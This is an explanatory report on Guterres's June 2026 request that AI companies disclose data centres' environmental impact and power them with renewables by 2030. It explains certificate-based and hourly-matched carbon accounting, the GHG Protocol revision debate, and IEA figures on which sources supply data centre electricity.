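# Guterres's June 2026 call for renewable-powered AI data centres, and how data centres were actually powered

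## What Guterres asked AI companies to do

On 23 June 2026 António Guterres, Secretary-General of the United Nations, asked the large artificial intelligence (AI) companies to publish the environmental impact of their data centres and to run them on renewable energy by 2030. He made the request, which he called the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative, at London Climate Action Week, a yearly meeting of policymakers, company executives and campaigners. Data centres are buildings full of computer servers that run much of the internet and nearly all of today's AI. They need a great deal of electricity for computing and cooling.

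Most of the speech concerned fossil fuels. Guterres set out seven steps for climate and energy policy, and data centres were the third. In the published text, *Secretary-General's special address at London Climate Action Week* (2026), the request is a single sentence. He asked every major AI company to "measure and publicly disclose the full environmental impact of its ...", meaning the greenhouse gases they cause and the water and land they use, and to "commit to power every data centre with renewable energy by 2030". A company could disclose its impact without reducing it, but the renewable energy commitment would oblige it to change what electricity it buys or generates.

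### Renewable and carbon-free

Renewable energy is electricity from wind, sun, water, geothermal heat or biomass. Carbon-free energy is electricity generated without direct carbon dioxide emissions, and companies use the term to put nuclear power together with renewables. A reactor emits no carbon dioxide while it runs, but it consumes uranium, which nature does not replenish, so nuclear power counts as carbon-free and not as renewable. (Biomass is an awkward case in the other direction, since burning it does release carbon dioxide.)

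News coverage blurred the distinction between "renewable" and "clean" energy. The Associated Press story ran in one Canadian newspaper under the headline *AI companies should release environmental impact, commit to clean energy* (St. John, 2026). "Clean" has no fixed meaning and often includes nuclear power. Guterres contributed to the confusion by using "clean energy" throughout the address, but he said "renewable" in the request itself and never mentioned nuclear power that day. In a speech a year earlier, he had treated nuclear power as separate from renewables. The same reporter's version for Fortune, *'It is time to come clean'* (St. John, 2026), explained the request as meaning technologies "such as wind and solar".

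The word "renewable" matters because it excludes nuclear power, which the industry had been planning to use. St. John noted that Amazon and Google planned to rely on both solar and nuclear power. Nuclear plants already supplied about 15% of the electricity that data centres use worldwide, compared with 27% from renewables. A data centre that gets 60% of its electricity from a reactor and 40% from wind farms can be called 100% carbon-free, but it is only 40% renewable and so doesn't meet Guterres's request as worded. He might have accepted such a company, since his objection was to fossil fuels, but his wording makes no exception for nuclear power.

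### Which companies, and how much electricity

Guterres addressed "every major AI company" without naming any. Bloomberg Law's *UN Unveils Proposal to Monitor AI's Environmental Impact* (2026) applied the renewable commitment to "hyperscalers", companies that run very large data centres worldwide, chiefly Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic are also major AI companies, but they rent much of their computing from hyperscalers and other operators. Guterres did not say whether his call covers only the data centres a company owns or all those it uses. If it covers only those it owns, the operators OpenAI rents from would be responsible for a large part of its electricity. If it covers all those it uses, OpenAI and those operators would both be responsible for the same servers.

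Comparing what data centres use with what power plants supply also means distinguishing capacity from energy, which people often confuse. Capacity is the most a plant can produce at one moment, in watts, megawatts or gigawatts. Energy is what it produces over time, in watt-hours, megawatt-hours or terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). A 10-watt LED bulb draws 10 watts whenever it is on, and the energy it uses depends on how long someone leaves it on. Generating one typical AI image takes about 2.9 watt-hours, enough to run that bulb for 17 minutes, according to *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), the United Nations University report behind the initiative. A long, high-resolution AI video takes about 415 watt-hours, enough to run the bulb for 42 hours.

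The same arithmetic applies to power plants. One gigawatt of capacity running at full output for a year yields 8.76 terawatt-hours. A gas plant can come fairly close to that. A solar farm of the same capacity generates only a fraction of the gas plant's yearly energy, because it produces nothing at night and much less under cloud. Companies tend to announce new supply in gigawatts and report consumption in megawatt-hours or terawatt-hours, and a gigawatt of one source does not simply replace a gigawatt of another.

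### The reasons he gave

Guterres opened with climate change, pointing to the eleven hottest years on record, and then turned to a second crisis, in energy. UNifeed's *London / Guterres Climate and Energy* (2026) explains that the conflict involving Iran, Israel and the United States had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Guterres called the result "the mother of all energy shocks" and, citing the International Energy Agency (IEA), said it was on the scale of the 1970s oil crises and the aftermath of Russia's invasion of Ukraine combined. He argued that generating electricity from sun and wind makes a country more secure because it buys less fuel at prices that foreign wars can affect.

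That is a good argument for countries that import their fuel, but a weaker one for the United States, which produces its own gas and hosts nearly half the world's data centres.

He also argued from cost, saying that since 2010 the price of solar power had fallen by almost 90%, onshore wind by more than 70% and battery storage by 95%, and that more than 90% of new renewable capacity was cheaper than the cheapest fossil alternative. But generating electricity is only part of the cost. A data centre runs all night, so its owner also has to pay for storage or another source of power after dark, though cheaper batteries help. Later in the speech, Guterres said that clean energy projects sometimes wait years for a grid connection, which may well matter more than price to a company racing to open its next site.

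Guterres then said that data centres already used more electricity than most nations. By 2030, he said, they could use more than all but five, along with enough water for the basic needs of the 1.3 billion people of sub-Saharan Africa. He also said it was unfair that people living near new data centres often learn little about how they will affect the area. His electricity and water figures match those in the United Nations University report, and they need some explanation.

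### The United Nations University report

The university's Institute for Water, Environment and Health, based in Canada, published the report on 3 June 2026. The institute's announcement, *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026), says the report's recommendations inspired Guterres's request.

Aczel and colleagues took published estimates of how much electricity data centres use and multiplied them by the average footprint of a kilowatt-hour of electricity worldwide. They measured that footprint in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (a unit that converts all greenhouse gases into carbon dioxide), litres of water and square centimetres of land.

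| Estimates by Aczel and colleagues | 2025 | 2030, projected |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, all data centres | 448 TWh | 945 TWh |
| Electricity, AI workloads only | about 93 TWh | about 378 TWh |
| Carbon footprint, all data centres | 189 million tonnes | 399 million tonnes |
| Water footprint, all data centres | 4.5 trillion litres | 9.3 trillion litres |
| Land footprint, all data centres | 6,900 km² | 14,500 km² |

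Spread over the 8,760 hours of a year, 448 terawatt-hours is a steady draw of about 51 gigawatts, and 945 is about 108.

Dividing the carbon totals by the electricity use gives 0.42 kilograms per kilowatt-hour in both 2025 and 2030. The projection therefore assumes that the world's electricity will be as carbon-intensive in 2030 as it was in 2025, and the footprints grow only because consumption does. This is adequate for illustrating scale but weak as a forecast, and the method does not account for anything a company does to clean up its electricity supply.

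A world average also hides how much a server's carbon footprint depends on its location. According to the report, the carbon footprint of a kilowatt-hour is 62% above the global average in Indonesia, 18% below it in the United States, and around 90% below it in France, Sweden and Switzerland. Outside researchers have to use averages when companies do not publish consumption for each site, which is probably the best argument for the disclosure Guterres asked for.

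Two of Guterres's claims omit details in the report. He said that if data centres were a country, their electricity use would have ranked 11th in the world in 2025 and would rank sixth in 2030. Those rankings cover all data centres, including those that stream films and process bank payments. AI accounted for roughly a fifth of that electricity in 2025, and the report projects a 40% share in 2030. AI workloads alone would have ranked 39th in 2025. The speech also gives the impression that data centres themselves use the 9.3 trillion litres of water, but that figure is the water used to produce their electricity. It excludes the water operators use on site for cooling, which is what local protests are usually about.

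The report also fits poorly with the other half of Guterres's request, the 2030 renewable target. It calls for standardised disclosure, with separate figures for training and running AI models, but sets no such target, and it questions whether renewable supply makes a data centre green. It calculates that replacing coal with bioenergy cuts carbon by 72% on average but multiplies the water footprint more than thirtyfold and the land footprint a hundredfold. In Brazil, where hydropower dominates, electricity has a carbon footprint 77% below the global average, but its water and land footprints are nearly three times the average. Miriam Aczel, the lead author, warned in UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026) that relying on renewables could mean "solving one problem while creating other problems". The case for renewables as a climate measure still stands, but the kind of renewable matters, and Guterres's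 sentence doesn't distinguish between wind farms and wood-burning plants.

### What was new since July 2025

Guterres had made much of this request before. In his speech in New York on 22 July 2025, *Secretary-General's remarks on Climate Action "A Moment of Opportunity"*, he called on "every major tech firm" to "power all data centres with 100% renewables by 2030". He also told technology companies and other industries in that speech to use water sustainably in their cooling systems, but he did not ask anyone to disclose information.

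The June 2026 call was new mainly in asking for disclosure and in giving the initiative a name. Guterres now wanted companies to report their water use, where the year before he had wanted them to change it. His request on renewables was nearly the same as in 2025. He dropped the 100% figure, but "every data centre" leaves little room for other power sources, and S&P Global's *UN chief urges AI firms to disclose environmental impact* (2026) interprets the request as entirely renewable supply. However, he now asked companies to *commit* to powering their data centres with renewables, which they can do much faster than actually switching, as he had asked in 2025.

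The deadline was still 2030, now eleven months closer. The demand projection was also unchanged. The UN report that accompanied the 2025 speech had already projected that data centres' electricity use would rise from 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 945 in 2030, according to TechInformed's *UN secretary general calls on data centre industry*. In July 2025, Reuters' *UN chief urges tech sector to power data centers with renewables* described the industry as turning to gas and coal plants to meet its needs. In June 2026, the agency's *UN chief calls on AI firms to come clean on environmental costs* reported that many AI firms were still turning to gas, or promoting nuclear, for new projects.

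### What the initiative lacked at its launch

When Guterres spoke, neither he nor the United Nations University named any company that had signed up. Participation was voluntary, and an official told Schonhardt for *UN chief urges AI industry to quit fossil fuels* (2026) that the UN had not asked for the industry's views beforehand. Accounts differed on whether the initiative already existed. The university announced its launch, Guterres said he was "proposing" it, and Bloomberg Law wrote of a plan to create it.

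The initiative had no reporting template. This is a serious gap, because United Nations University listed comparability between companies as one of the initiative's aims, and companies that choose their own methods will publish figures that can't be compared. Without a template, it is unclear whether the water figure should include the water used to generate electricity or only the water used for cooling, and whether companies should count data centres they rent. The UN could have built on existing work. Less than a month earlier, the G7 governments had compiled an *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (2026) for measuring and reporting the energy and resources that AI models need. Guterres did not adopt any of these schemes or say how his own would relate to them.

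Guterres set no deadline for companies to respond, and he did not say whether "by 2030" means the start or the end of that year. His term ends on 31 December 2026 (Wright, 2026, *'No more hidden costs'*), so any follow-up after that will fall to his successor.

Guterres also proposed no way to enforce his request to AI companies. Earlier in the speech, he had said that "voluntary action is no longer enough" on methane, a greenhouse gas that leaks from oil and gas operations, and had asked governments to set a standard for the industry. Yet he asked AI companies only for voluntary action. A Secretary-General cannot regulate companies, but he could have asked governments to require the disclosure, as Aczel and colleagues had recommended.

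Guterres's most consequential omission was not defining "power". A company might run a cable from a solar farm to its servers. It might buy renewable electricity that matches its consumption hour by hour on the same grid. Or it might buy enough to match its consumption over a whole year, from wherever it is cheapest, while its servers draw from a grid that runs on coal and gas. Companies already describe that last arrangement as running on renewable energy, and nothing Guterres said rules it out.

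## How a company can call its electricity renewable

Companies can call their electricity renewable because they trade in certificates, which exist because nobody can trace electricity through a grid. Every power plant on a grid feeds the same network of wires, and every customer draws from it. The current's path depends on the electrical properties of the lines and on who is using power at that moment, not on contracts.

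A grid is often compared to a lake fed by several streams, because nobody can tell which plant supplied a given customer, just as nobody can tell which stream filled a given bucket. Unlike a lake, however, a grid stores almost nothing, so plants have to generate electricity at nearly the moment customers use it. A server running at midnight therefore cannot be using solar power unless a battery stored it earlier.

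An energy certificate is a tradable record that one megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity was generated from a stated source. Americans call it a renewable energy certificate, and Europeans call it a Guarantee of Origin. The owner of a wind farm receives one for each MWh generated and can sell it with the electricity or separately. Whoever retires the certificate, permanently removing it from the market, may claim to have used the wind power. A company that buys only certificates still draws the same electricity from the same utility. A company that signs a power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term contract with a particular plant, usually gets the certificates, even if the contract is settled in cash and the plant delivers no electricity to the company.

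The rules on when and where the megawatt-hour must have been generated are loose. They come from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol), whose standards for counting corporate emissions are among the most widely used. Its 2015 guidance says that certificates should match the time of consumption "as closely as possible" and come from the same market. The GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* acknowledges that, in practice, companies use certificates from any time in the same year and from anywhere in a national or multi-country market, such as the European Union or the United States and Canada together. A data centre in Virginia can claim wind power from Texas, even though Texas has a largely separate grid.

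The guidance also doesn't require a purchase to be additional, which means causing clean generation that would not otherwise have existed. A twenty-year contract is probably additional if a bank agrees to finance a new wind farm because of it. A certificate from a dam that has run for forty years is very unlikely to be additional, because the dam would have run anyway, but it counts the same in the company's accounts.

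### Two totals for the same electricity

Accountants sort a company's greenhouse gas emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers what the company emits directly, including from any gas turbines it owns beside a data centre. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, heat or steam it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its supply chain, and an AI company that rents cloud computing usually counts the emissions from the servers' electricity there.

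Companies have to report Scope 2 in two ways, according to the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). The location-based method uses the average mix of the local grid:

*Location-based emissions = electricity consumed × average carbon intensity of the grid*

The market-based method uses the contracts and certificates the company holds:

*Market-based emissions = (electricity covered by contracts × carbon intensity of the contracted sources) + (remaining electricity × carbon intensity of the residual mix)*

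Carbon intensity is emissions per unit of electricity. Wind and solar farms have a carbon intensity of zero in these accounts, so a company that covers all its consumption with their certificates reports market-based emissions of zero. The residual mix is the electricity that nobody has claimed through a certificate. It usually has a higher carbon intensity than the grid average because buyers have claimed much of the wind and solar power.

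### A 100 MW data centre and a 400 MW solar farm

Suppose a data centre draws a constant 100 megawatts (MW), or 2,400 MWh a day, and its owner contracts for all the electricity and certificates from a 400 MW solar farm. For simplicity, the farm runs at full output for six hours a day and then stops, so it also produces 2,400 MWh a day. The data centre and the farm are on a small grid with other customers, who draw a constant 300 MW. Gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh supply whatever the solar farm doesn't. The solar farm therefore powers the whole grid for six hours a day, and gas powers it for the other eighteen.

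Annual matching compares only the totals. The company bought as much solar electricity as it used, so it is 100% matched. Hourly matching counts solar electricity only up to what the data centre used in the same hour:

*Hourly matching = the smaller of consumption and contracted generation in each hour, added up over all hours ÷ total consumption*

The smaller figure is 100 MWh in each sunny hour and zero in each dark hour, which adds up to 600 MWh out of 2,400, or 25%. The farm's other 1,800 MWh go to the neighbours at midday. Gas plants supply the 1,800 MWh that the data centre uses in the dark, emitting 720 tonnes a day.

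The location-based total is calculated from the average carbon intensity of the whole grid. The grid uses 9,600 MWh a day, of which 7,200 come from gas, so its average intensity is 0.3 tonnes per MWh.

| Method | Calculation | Tonnes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 2,400 × 0.3 | 720 |
| Market-based, annual matching | 2,400 × 0 | 0 |
| Market-based, hourly matching | (600 × 0) + (1,800 × 0.4) | 720 |

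Under the current rules, the company can truthfully report 100% renewable electricity and zero market-based emissions while gas plants run its servers for three quarters of the day. Its location-based emissions come to about 263,000 tonnes a year. If the solar farm were on a different grid in the same certificate market, the data centre's grid would run entirely on gas, and the data centre's location-based emissions would rise to 960 tonnes a day. Its market-based emissions would still be zero.

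The 720 tonnes should appear in the neighbours' accounts. The neighbours use 7,200 MWh a day, and because the data centre's owner has claimed all the solar power, their residual mix is entirely gas. At 0.4 tonnes per MWh, they would report 2,880 tonnes, which is everything the gas plants emit. But companies may currently use the grid average where no residual mix is available. At that average of 0.3 tonnes per MWh, the neighbours would report only 2,160 tonnes, and 720 tonnes would be missing from everyone's market-based accounts.

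### The fight over the rules

Brander, Gillenwater and Ascui called the market-based method "creative accounting" in the title of a 2018 paper. An open letter on the website of the Clean Air Task Force (2026), an environmental group, cites the paper. The GHG Protocol began revising its guidance in 2022 and consulted on a proposal from 20 October 2025 to 31 January 2026.

The proposal would keep both methods but tighten the market-based one. Large companies would have to match their consumption hour by hour with certificates from plants that could plausibly deliver power to the place of use. Companies could no longer use the grid average for unmatched electricity and would instead have to use a residual mix or, where none exists, a fossil fuel figure. Every customer would get a proportional share of generation that the law mandates or the public funds, so companies could not buy it up. Smaller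 organisations would be exempt from hourly matching, and the GHG Protocol was considering a clause to protect existing long-term contracts.

Of the 909 respondents who rated the hourly rule, 70% gave it little or no support and 22% supported it, according to the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026).

| Respondents | Number | Support | Little or no support |
|---|---|---|---|
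| Companies | 429 | 12% | 82% |
| Industry groups | 76 | 12% | 82% |
| Energy suppliers and utilities | 81 | 26% | 62% |
| Non-profit organisations | 71 | 49% | 45% |
| Academics | 31 | 48% | 45% |
| Data and software providers | 21 | 81% | 19% |

The respondents chose to take part, so these figures are not a representative poll of informed opinion. Software providers, the most supportive group in the table, might sell tools for complying with the rule. Nearly half the respondents were companies that might have to follow it, but excluding them raises support only to about 31%.

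Among opponents, 87% feared that the rule would discourage companies from buying clean energy at all, and 86% objected to the cost and paperwork. Some pointed to markets outside North America and Europe, especially in Africa and Asia, where hourly data and certificates may be hard to get. These objections are serious for a retailer with small shops in forty countries but much weaker for a hyperscaler, which runs a few very large sites, as a few respondents noted. The GHG Protocol expected its exemptions to free most of the companies that report to CDP, a disclosure programme, from the rule, which would still cover the vast majority of electricity use. Google already tracks clean energy by the hour using time-stamped certificates (Stauffer, 2026, *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*).

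Other hyperscalers are less supportive of stricter rules. Amazon joined Apple and the equipment maker Schneider Electric in a letter warning that the rules would slow companies' shift to clean energy, according to the article *Apple, Amazon, Schneider Electric Warn GHG Protocol That Tougher Scope 2 Reporting*.

Some opponents made the more basic argument that if nobody can trace electricity through a grid, matching it by the hour is no more accurate than matching it by the year. Hourly matching can't show which plant supplied a server, but it does rule out physically impossible claims, such as using solar power at night without storage. RECS, an association for the certificate trade, raised the better objection that two companies could both report 50% hourly matching when one had covered the hours in which clean power is scarce and the other only the hours in which it is plentiful. The percentage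 wouldn't show the large difference in cost and effect.

Supporters of the hourly rule include ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators. Britain's system operator found that the rule could make companies' claims more credible and encourage storage. In the consultation, 96% of those who backed the rule said it better reflects how grids work.

In an informal poll in July 2026, a supermajority of the GHG Protocol's independent standards board favoured developing two market-based metrics, with different claims attached, instead of choosing between the two camps. Each metric would reflect one of two theories of how corporate purchases clean up a grid, described in the board's minutes, the GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026). The "three pillars" theory is that purchases work when they match the hour of use, come from a grid that can deliver the power, and pay for new plants.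 The original proposal had left out the third pillar, called additionality. The "market expansion" theory is that annual matching, with broad geographic limits or none, keeps buying simple, so more companies do it and more money reaches renewable energy. The board did not settle whether companies would have to report both metrics.

A technical working group will work out the details. The GHG Protocol (2026) plans another consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and a final standard, combined with the International Organization for Standardization's, in the fourth quarter of 2028. It had earlier expected to publish in late 2027 and then phase the rules in over several years. If the phase-in still takes that long, companies may still be able to use annual matching in their accounts for 2030, the year of Guterres's deadline.

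Other organisations can act sooner. Trellis reports in *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul* that the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks companies' climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now. But Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* that the SBTi will require major electricity users to disclose how well their consumption matches renewable generation by the hour. That disclosure would give outsiders most of what they need to judge a claim of renewable power.

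### Counting avoided emissions instead

Both Scope 2 methods divide a grid's emissions among its customers. A rival proposal is to credit a company for the emissions its purchase prevents, wherever that happens. Accountants call this consequential accounting, and the usual calculation is:

*Avoided emissions = electricity generated × (w × build margin + (1 − w) × operating margin)*

The operating margin is the carbon intensity of the existing plants that run less because of the new one. The build margin is the carbon intensity of the plants that developers would otherwise have built. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much each margin counts. The GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 public consultation on Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026) included a question on how to choose w.

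In the example, both margins are gas power, which emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh, so the solar farm avoids 960 tonnes of emissions a day. If the farm replaced coal power, at roughly 0.9 tonnes per MWh, it would avoid 2,160 tonnes. If the farm would have been built without the contract, the purchase avoids no emissions. A company with a fixed budget should therefore pay for new plants on the dirtiest grids, even where it has no servers.

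Gavin McCormick of WattTime, a nonprofit that promotes this approach, told Trellis that the approach offers "cheap but more impactful options" than either side offers in the argument about matching. The GHG Protocol had sent the idea to a separate project on reporting the effects of climate actions. After the consultation, it agreed to reconsider the role of such reporting for electricity.

Avoided emissions are probably the best of these measures for deciding how to spend money. But somebody has to estimate what would have happened without the purchase, and the company paying for the estimate benefits from a high figure. Avoided emissions also don't measure whether data centres run on renewable power, which is what Guterres called for. A company may do more good by replacing coal power in India with solar than by cleaning up its supply in Virginia, but its servers in Virginia would still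 run on whatever power the grid there supplies. The GHG Protocol advises companies to report their physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of their actions separately, without subtracting one from another.

### What models of the grid find

Whether hourly matching reduces emissions or only improves the accounting depends on how the rest of the grid responds, so researchers study it with computer models. A typical model contains the existing power plants, the demand in each hour and the cost of building and running each kind of plant. It calculates the cheapest way to meet demand when companies match annually and when they match hourly, and the researchers compare the emissions and costs.

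The effect of annual matching varies from grid to grid. According to the GHG Protocol, several studies found that where renewable power can already compete on price, companies can meet annual targets without contributing much to decarbonisation. It adds that other research found annual matching effective in some settings, and cheaper than hourly matching. In the consultation, supporters of the hourly rule cited modelling from Princeton University's Zero Lab, the Technical University of Berlin and the International Energy Agency. Opponents cited models that project higher costs, which they warned would drive buyers away.

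The solar example shows how both sets of results can be right. The table compares the grid's daily emissions before the data centre is built with its emissions afterwards, when the company pays for a new solar farm and matches either annually or hourly. For hourly matching, the company also adds a battery to carry solar power into the night. In the second row, an older solar farm already meets all of the neighbours' demand during the six sunny hours.

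| Starting point | No data centre | Data centre, annual matching | Data centre, hourly matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| No solar on the grid | 2,880 tonnes | 2,880 tonnes | 2,880 tonnes |
| Plenty of solar by day | 2,160 tonnes | 2,880 tonnes | 2,160 tonnes |

On the grid without other solar power, annual matching fully offsets the data centre's emissions, because its solar farm saves as much gas at midday as the data centre uses at night. A battery would add cost without reducing emissions. On the grid that already has plenty of solar, the new farm's midday surplus only displaces output from existing solar farms. The data centre still needs gas power all night, so the grid emits 720 tonnes a day more than before, even though the company has matched 100% of its annual use with a new solar farm on the same grid. Hourly matching prevents that increase.

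This requires more equipment. The battery would have to deliver 1,800 MWh over eighteen hours. If it lost 15% of the energy put into it, the solar farm would have to grow from 400 MW to about 453 MW. Real grids are more complicated, and a company would also use wind power, which is often available at night. But as solar power spreads, more grids will look like the second row, and annual matching with solar will achieve less.

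### What "power every data centre with renewable energy" could mean

Guterres's sentence is open to at least four readings. For the 100 MW data centre, they would require very different things.

| Reading | What the company must do | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Annual certificates | Retire 876,000 renewable certificates a year from anywhere in the same market | Met, even if nobody builds anything |
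| Annual matching with new plants | Contract for new renewable plants that generate as much as the data centre uses | Met, if the contract got the solar farm built |
| Hourly matching on the same grid | Cover every hour with renewable generation that can reach the site | 25% met; the rest needs storage, or wind or other renewables at night |
| Physical supply | Run the servers from the company's own renewable plants and storage, without a fossil-fuelled grid | Not met |

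The words "every" and "renewable" in Guterres's request narrow all of these methods. "Every" means that a company would have to show the match for each data centre, so it couldn't make up for a gas-powered site in one country with extra wind power in another. "Renewable" excludes nuclear power, which makes hourly matching harder than it is for companies pursuing carbon-free energy, because they can count reactors that run through the night.

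Buying annual certificates is the cheapest option, but it fits least well with Guterres's call for renewable-powered data centres, because a company can do it without changing how anyone generates electricity. Requiring new renewable plants fixes that but still leaves servers running on gas after dark. Hourly matching on the same grid is probably the closest practical equivalent to what Guterres asked for. Also requiring new plants would make it stronger, because otherwise a company could outbid other customers for existing wind and hydropower.

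Physical supply is the most literal reading, but not necessarily the best for the climate. A data centre cut off from the grid would need enough panels, turbines and storage to get through the darkest, calmest week of the year. In most other weeks, it would have spare electricity that it couldn't sell.

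## What generates the electricity data centres use

Coal supplies about 30% of the electricity data centres use worldwide, more than any other source. Renewables supply 27%, natural gas 26% and nuclear power 15%, according to the IEA's *Energy supply for AI*, part of its April 2025 report on energy and AI. Coal and gas together supply 56%, about twice as much as renewables.

These shares describe physical supply and leave out contracts. The IEA counted the electricity generated at data centres and assumed that the rest of each site's electricity has the same mix of sources as the local grid. The estimate therefore resembles location-based accounting, and companies' claims to be 100% renewable don't affect it.

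The estimate is a grid average, so it can't show which plants ran more because a data centre opened. At first, the extra electricity usually comes from gas or coal plants, because local wind farms don't produce more when demand rises.

News coverage of Guterres's speech in June 2026 quoted the IEA's mix as current, although it was already 14 months old. The agency published an update in April 2026, but its executive summary, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, revised the demand figures without giving a new fuel mix. The IEA's Natalie Kauf didn't give one either in her June slides, *Powering the Digital Economy* (Kauf, 2026). The shares have probably changed little. Renewable output rose quickly in 2025 and nearly matched coal-fired generation worldwide, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, but much of the growth in data centres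 has been in the United States, where gas is the largest source.

### How much electricity, and how much of it is for AI

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, while the world's total electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The United Nations University's figure for the same year is 448 TWh.

Electricity consumption at AI-focused data centres, which contain large numbers of specialised AI chips, grew by 50% in 2025. The IEA expects them to use around 465 TWh in 2030, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Kauf puts the growth of conventional data centres over the same period at about 40%. The table gives the approximate figures these projections imply for each type.

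| Electricity use | 2025 | 2030, projected in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres | about 150 TWh | about 465 TWh |
| Other data centres | about 335 TWh | about 485 TWh |
| All data centres | 485 TWh | 950 TWh |

AI-focused sites used less than a third of data centres' electricity in 2025 and are projected to use about half in 2030. Treating the total for all data centres as AI's footprint therefore overstates it about threefold for 2025. AI's share can also be counted in different ways. The United Nations University estimated that AI workloads used 93 TWh in 2025, whereas the IEA counts the electricity used by buildings designed mainly for AI. These measures differ because some AI runs in ordinary data centres, and AI-focused sites may do other work.

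The IEA's projection for 2030 has barely changed since April 2025. In November 2026, its annual World Energy Outlook projected that data centres would use about 1,000 TWh of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The agency had already projected a doubling in April 2026 and slightly more than that in April 2025, though Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) presented the November projection as a warning.

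That stability is surprising given how fast the industry is changing. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume. But people are also turning to video generation and AI agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query. Shortages of memory chips, gas turbines and grid connections limit how many data centres can open before 2030, which makes much higher electricity use less likely. After 2030 the range of plausible outcomes is much wider.

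### Which sources will meet the growth

The IEA's April 2025 projection of future supply is still the most detailed. The agency expected renewables to meet nearly half of data centres' additional demand between 2024 and 2030, and coal and gas to meet over 40%. Nuclear power would matter more after 2030, when the agency expects the first small modular reactors to open.

The projection covers electricity generation, which rises from 460 TWh in 2024 to more than 1,000 TWh in 2030. Those figures are about a tenth higher than the agency's consumption figures, presumably because some electricity is lost on the way to the data centre. The 1,000 TWh in the November 2026 projection is consumption, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

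The IEA expects renewable generation for data centres to grow by 22% a year, which would take it from roughly 124 TWh in 2024 to about 410 TWh in 2030, or about 40% of the electricity they use. Coal and gas generation would also grow by more than 80%, from about 258 TWh to at least 470 TWh, although its share would fall from 56% to a little under half.

The mix also depends on how fast demand grows, and slower growth would make it cleaner. In Lift-Off, the agency's highest case, coal and gas supply nearly 50% of the additional electricity to 2030. Developers also build more wind and solar power in that case, but long queues for grid connections limit how much they can add, and fossil fuels meet most of the remaining increase in demand. Coal-fired generation for data centres grows twice as fast as in the central case. In the two cases where demand grows more slowly, renewables meet 55% or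 more of the increase.

Projected emissions depend on these assumptions. The IEA projected that carbon dioxide emissions from data centres' electricity would peak at around 320 million tonnes by 2030 and fall to 300 million in 2035. A year later, it projected about 350 million tonnes for 2035, double the current level. All of these figures are below the United Nations University's projection of 399 million tonnes for 2030, which assumes that grids get no cleaner.

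### How the mix differs by place

The United States and China are by far the largest markets. The Öko-Institut's *Climate Divide Data Centers*, from a German environmental research institute, puts American data centres at 247 TWh in 2025, just over half the world total, and European ones at 86 TWh, or 18%. (The institute also equates the world total of 485 TWh with 4% of global electricity. That must be too high, since the IEA expects 950 TWh to be only about 3% in 2030.)

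The IEA gives these shares for electricity that data centres physically use:

| | Coal | Natural gas | Renewables | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | about 30% | 26% | 27% | 15% |
| United States | about 15% | over 40% | 24% | about 20% |
| China | nearly 70% | very little | nearly 20% | close to 10% |

China's data centres are mostly in the east of the country, where coal dominates the grid. The government has been steering new ones towards the west, which has more wind and solar power, and some provinces require developers to build renewable plants alongside them. The IEA still expects coal and renewables each to add nearly 90 TWh a year to the supply of China's data centres by 2030. In the United States, it expects gas to add over 130 TWh and renewables 110 TWh. American gas and Chinese coal would together make up nearly all the worldwide growth in fossil-fuelled supply for data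 centres.

In Europe, the IEA expects renewables and nuclear power together to provide 85% of data centres' electricity by 2030. In Japan and South Korea, it expects their combined share to rise from 35% to nearly 60%.

European countries can differ greatly from the European average. Based on carbon figures from the United Nations University, a data centre that draws a constant 100 megawatts would have a carbon footprint of about 370,000 tonnes a year at the world average, about 300,000 in the United States and about 37,000 in France or Sweden.

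France gets most of its electricity from nuclear reactors, which don't count towards the renewable power Guterres asked for. A data centre on a grid with more wind power and more coal could be closer to meeting his request while emitting several times as much carbon as one in France. Moving a server from Ohio to France would probably cut carbon emissions more than many renewable energy contracts would, although companies also choose sites for land, taxes and fast connections to customers.

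The IEA expects data centres to increase coal and gas generation in the near term, both from existing plants and from new ones built to meet the demand. In the United States, a utility that expects a large new customer also has a reason to postpone closing an old coal plant. But coal use can rise for other reasons. Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030 report finds* (2026) attributed a recent increase in US coal use partly to higher natural gas prices, which make coal plants cheaper to run by comparison. A postponed closure is therefore evidence of data centres' effect only if the utility or its regulator gave their demand as the reason.

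### The emissions of America's largest data centres

*Assessing the carbon emissions and energy consumption of US hyperscale data centres*, a Harvard-led study published in *Nature Sustainability* on 16 November 2026, estimated emissions for individual buildings. It found that 403 of the largest American data centres caused about 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in a year, roughly as much as Denmark.

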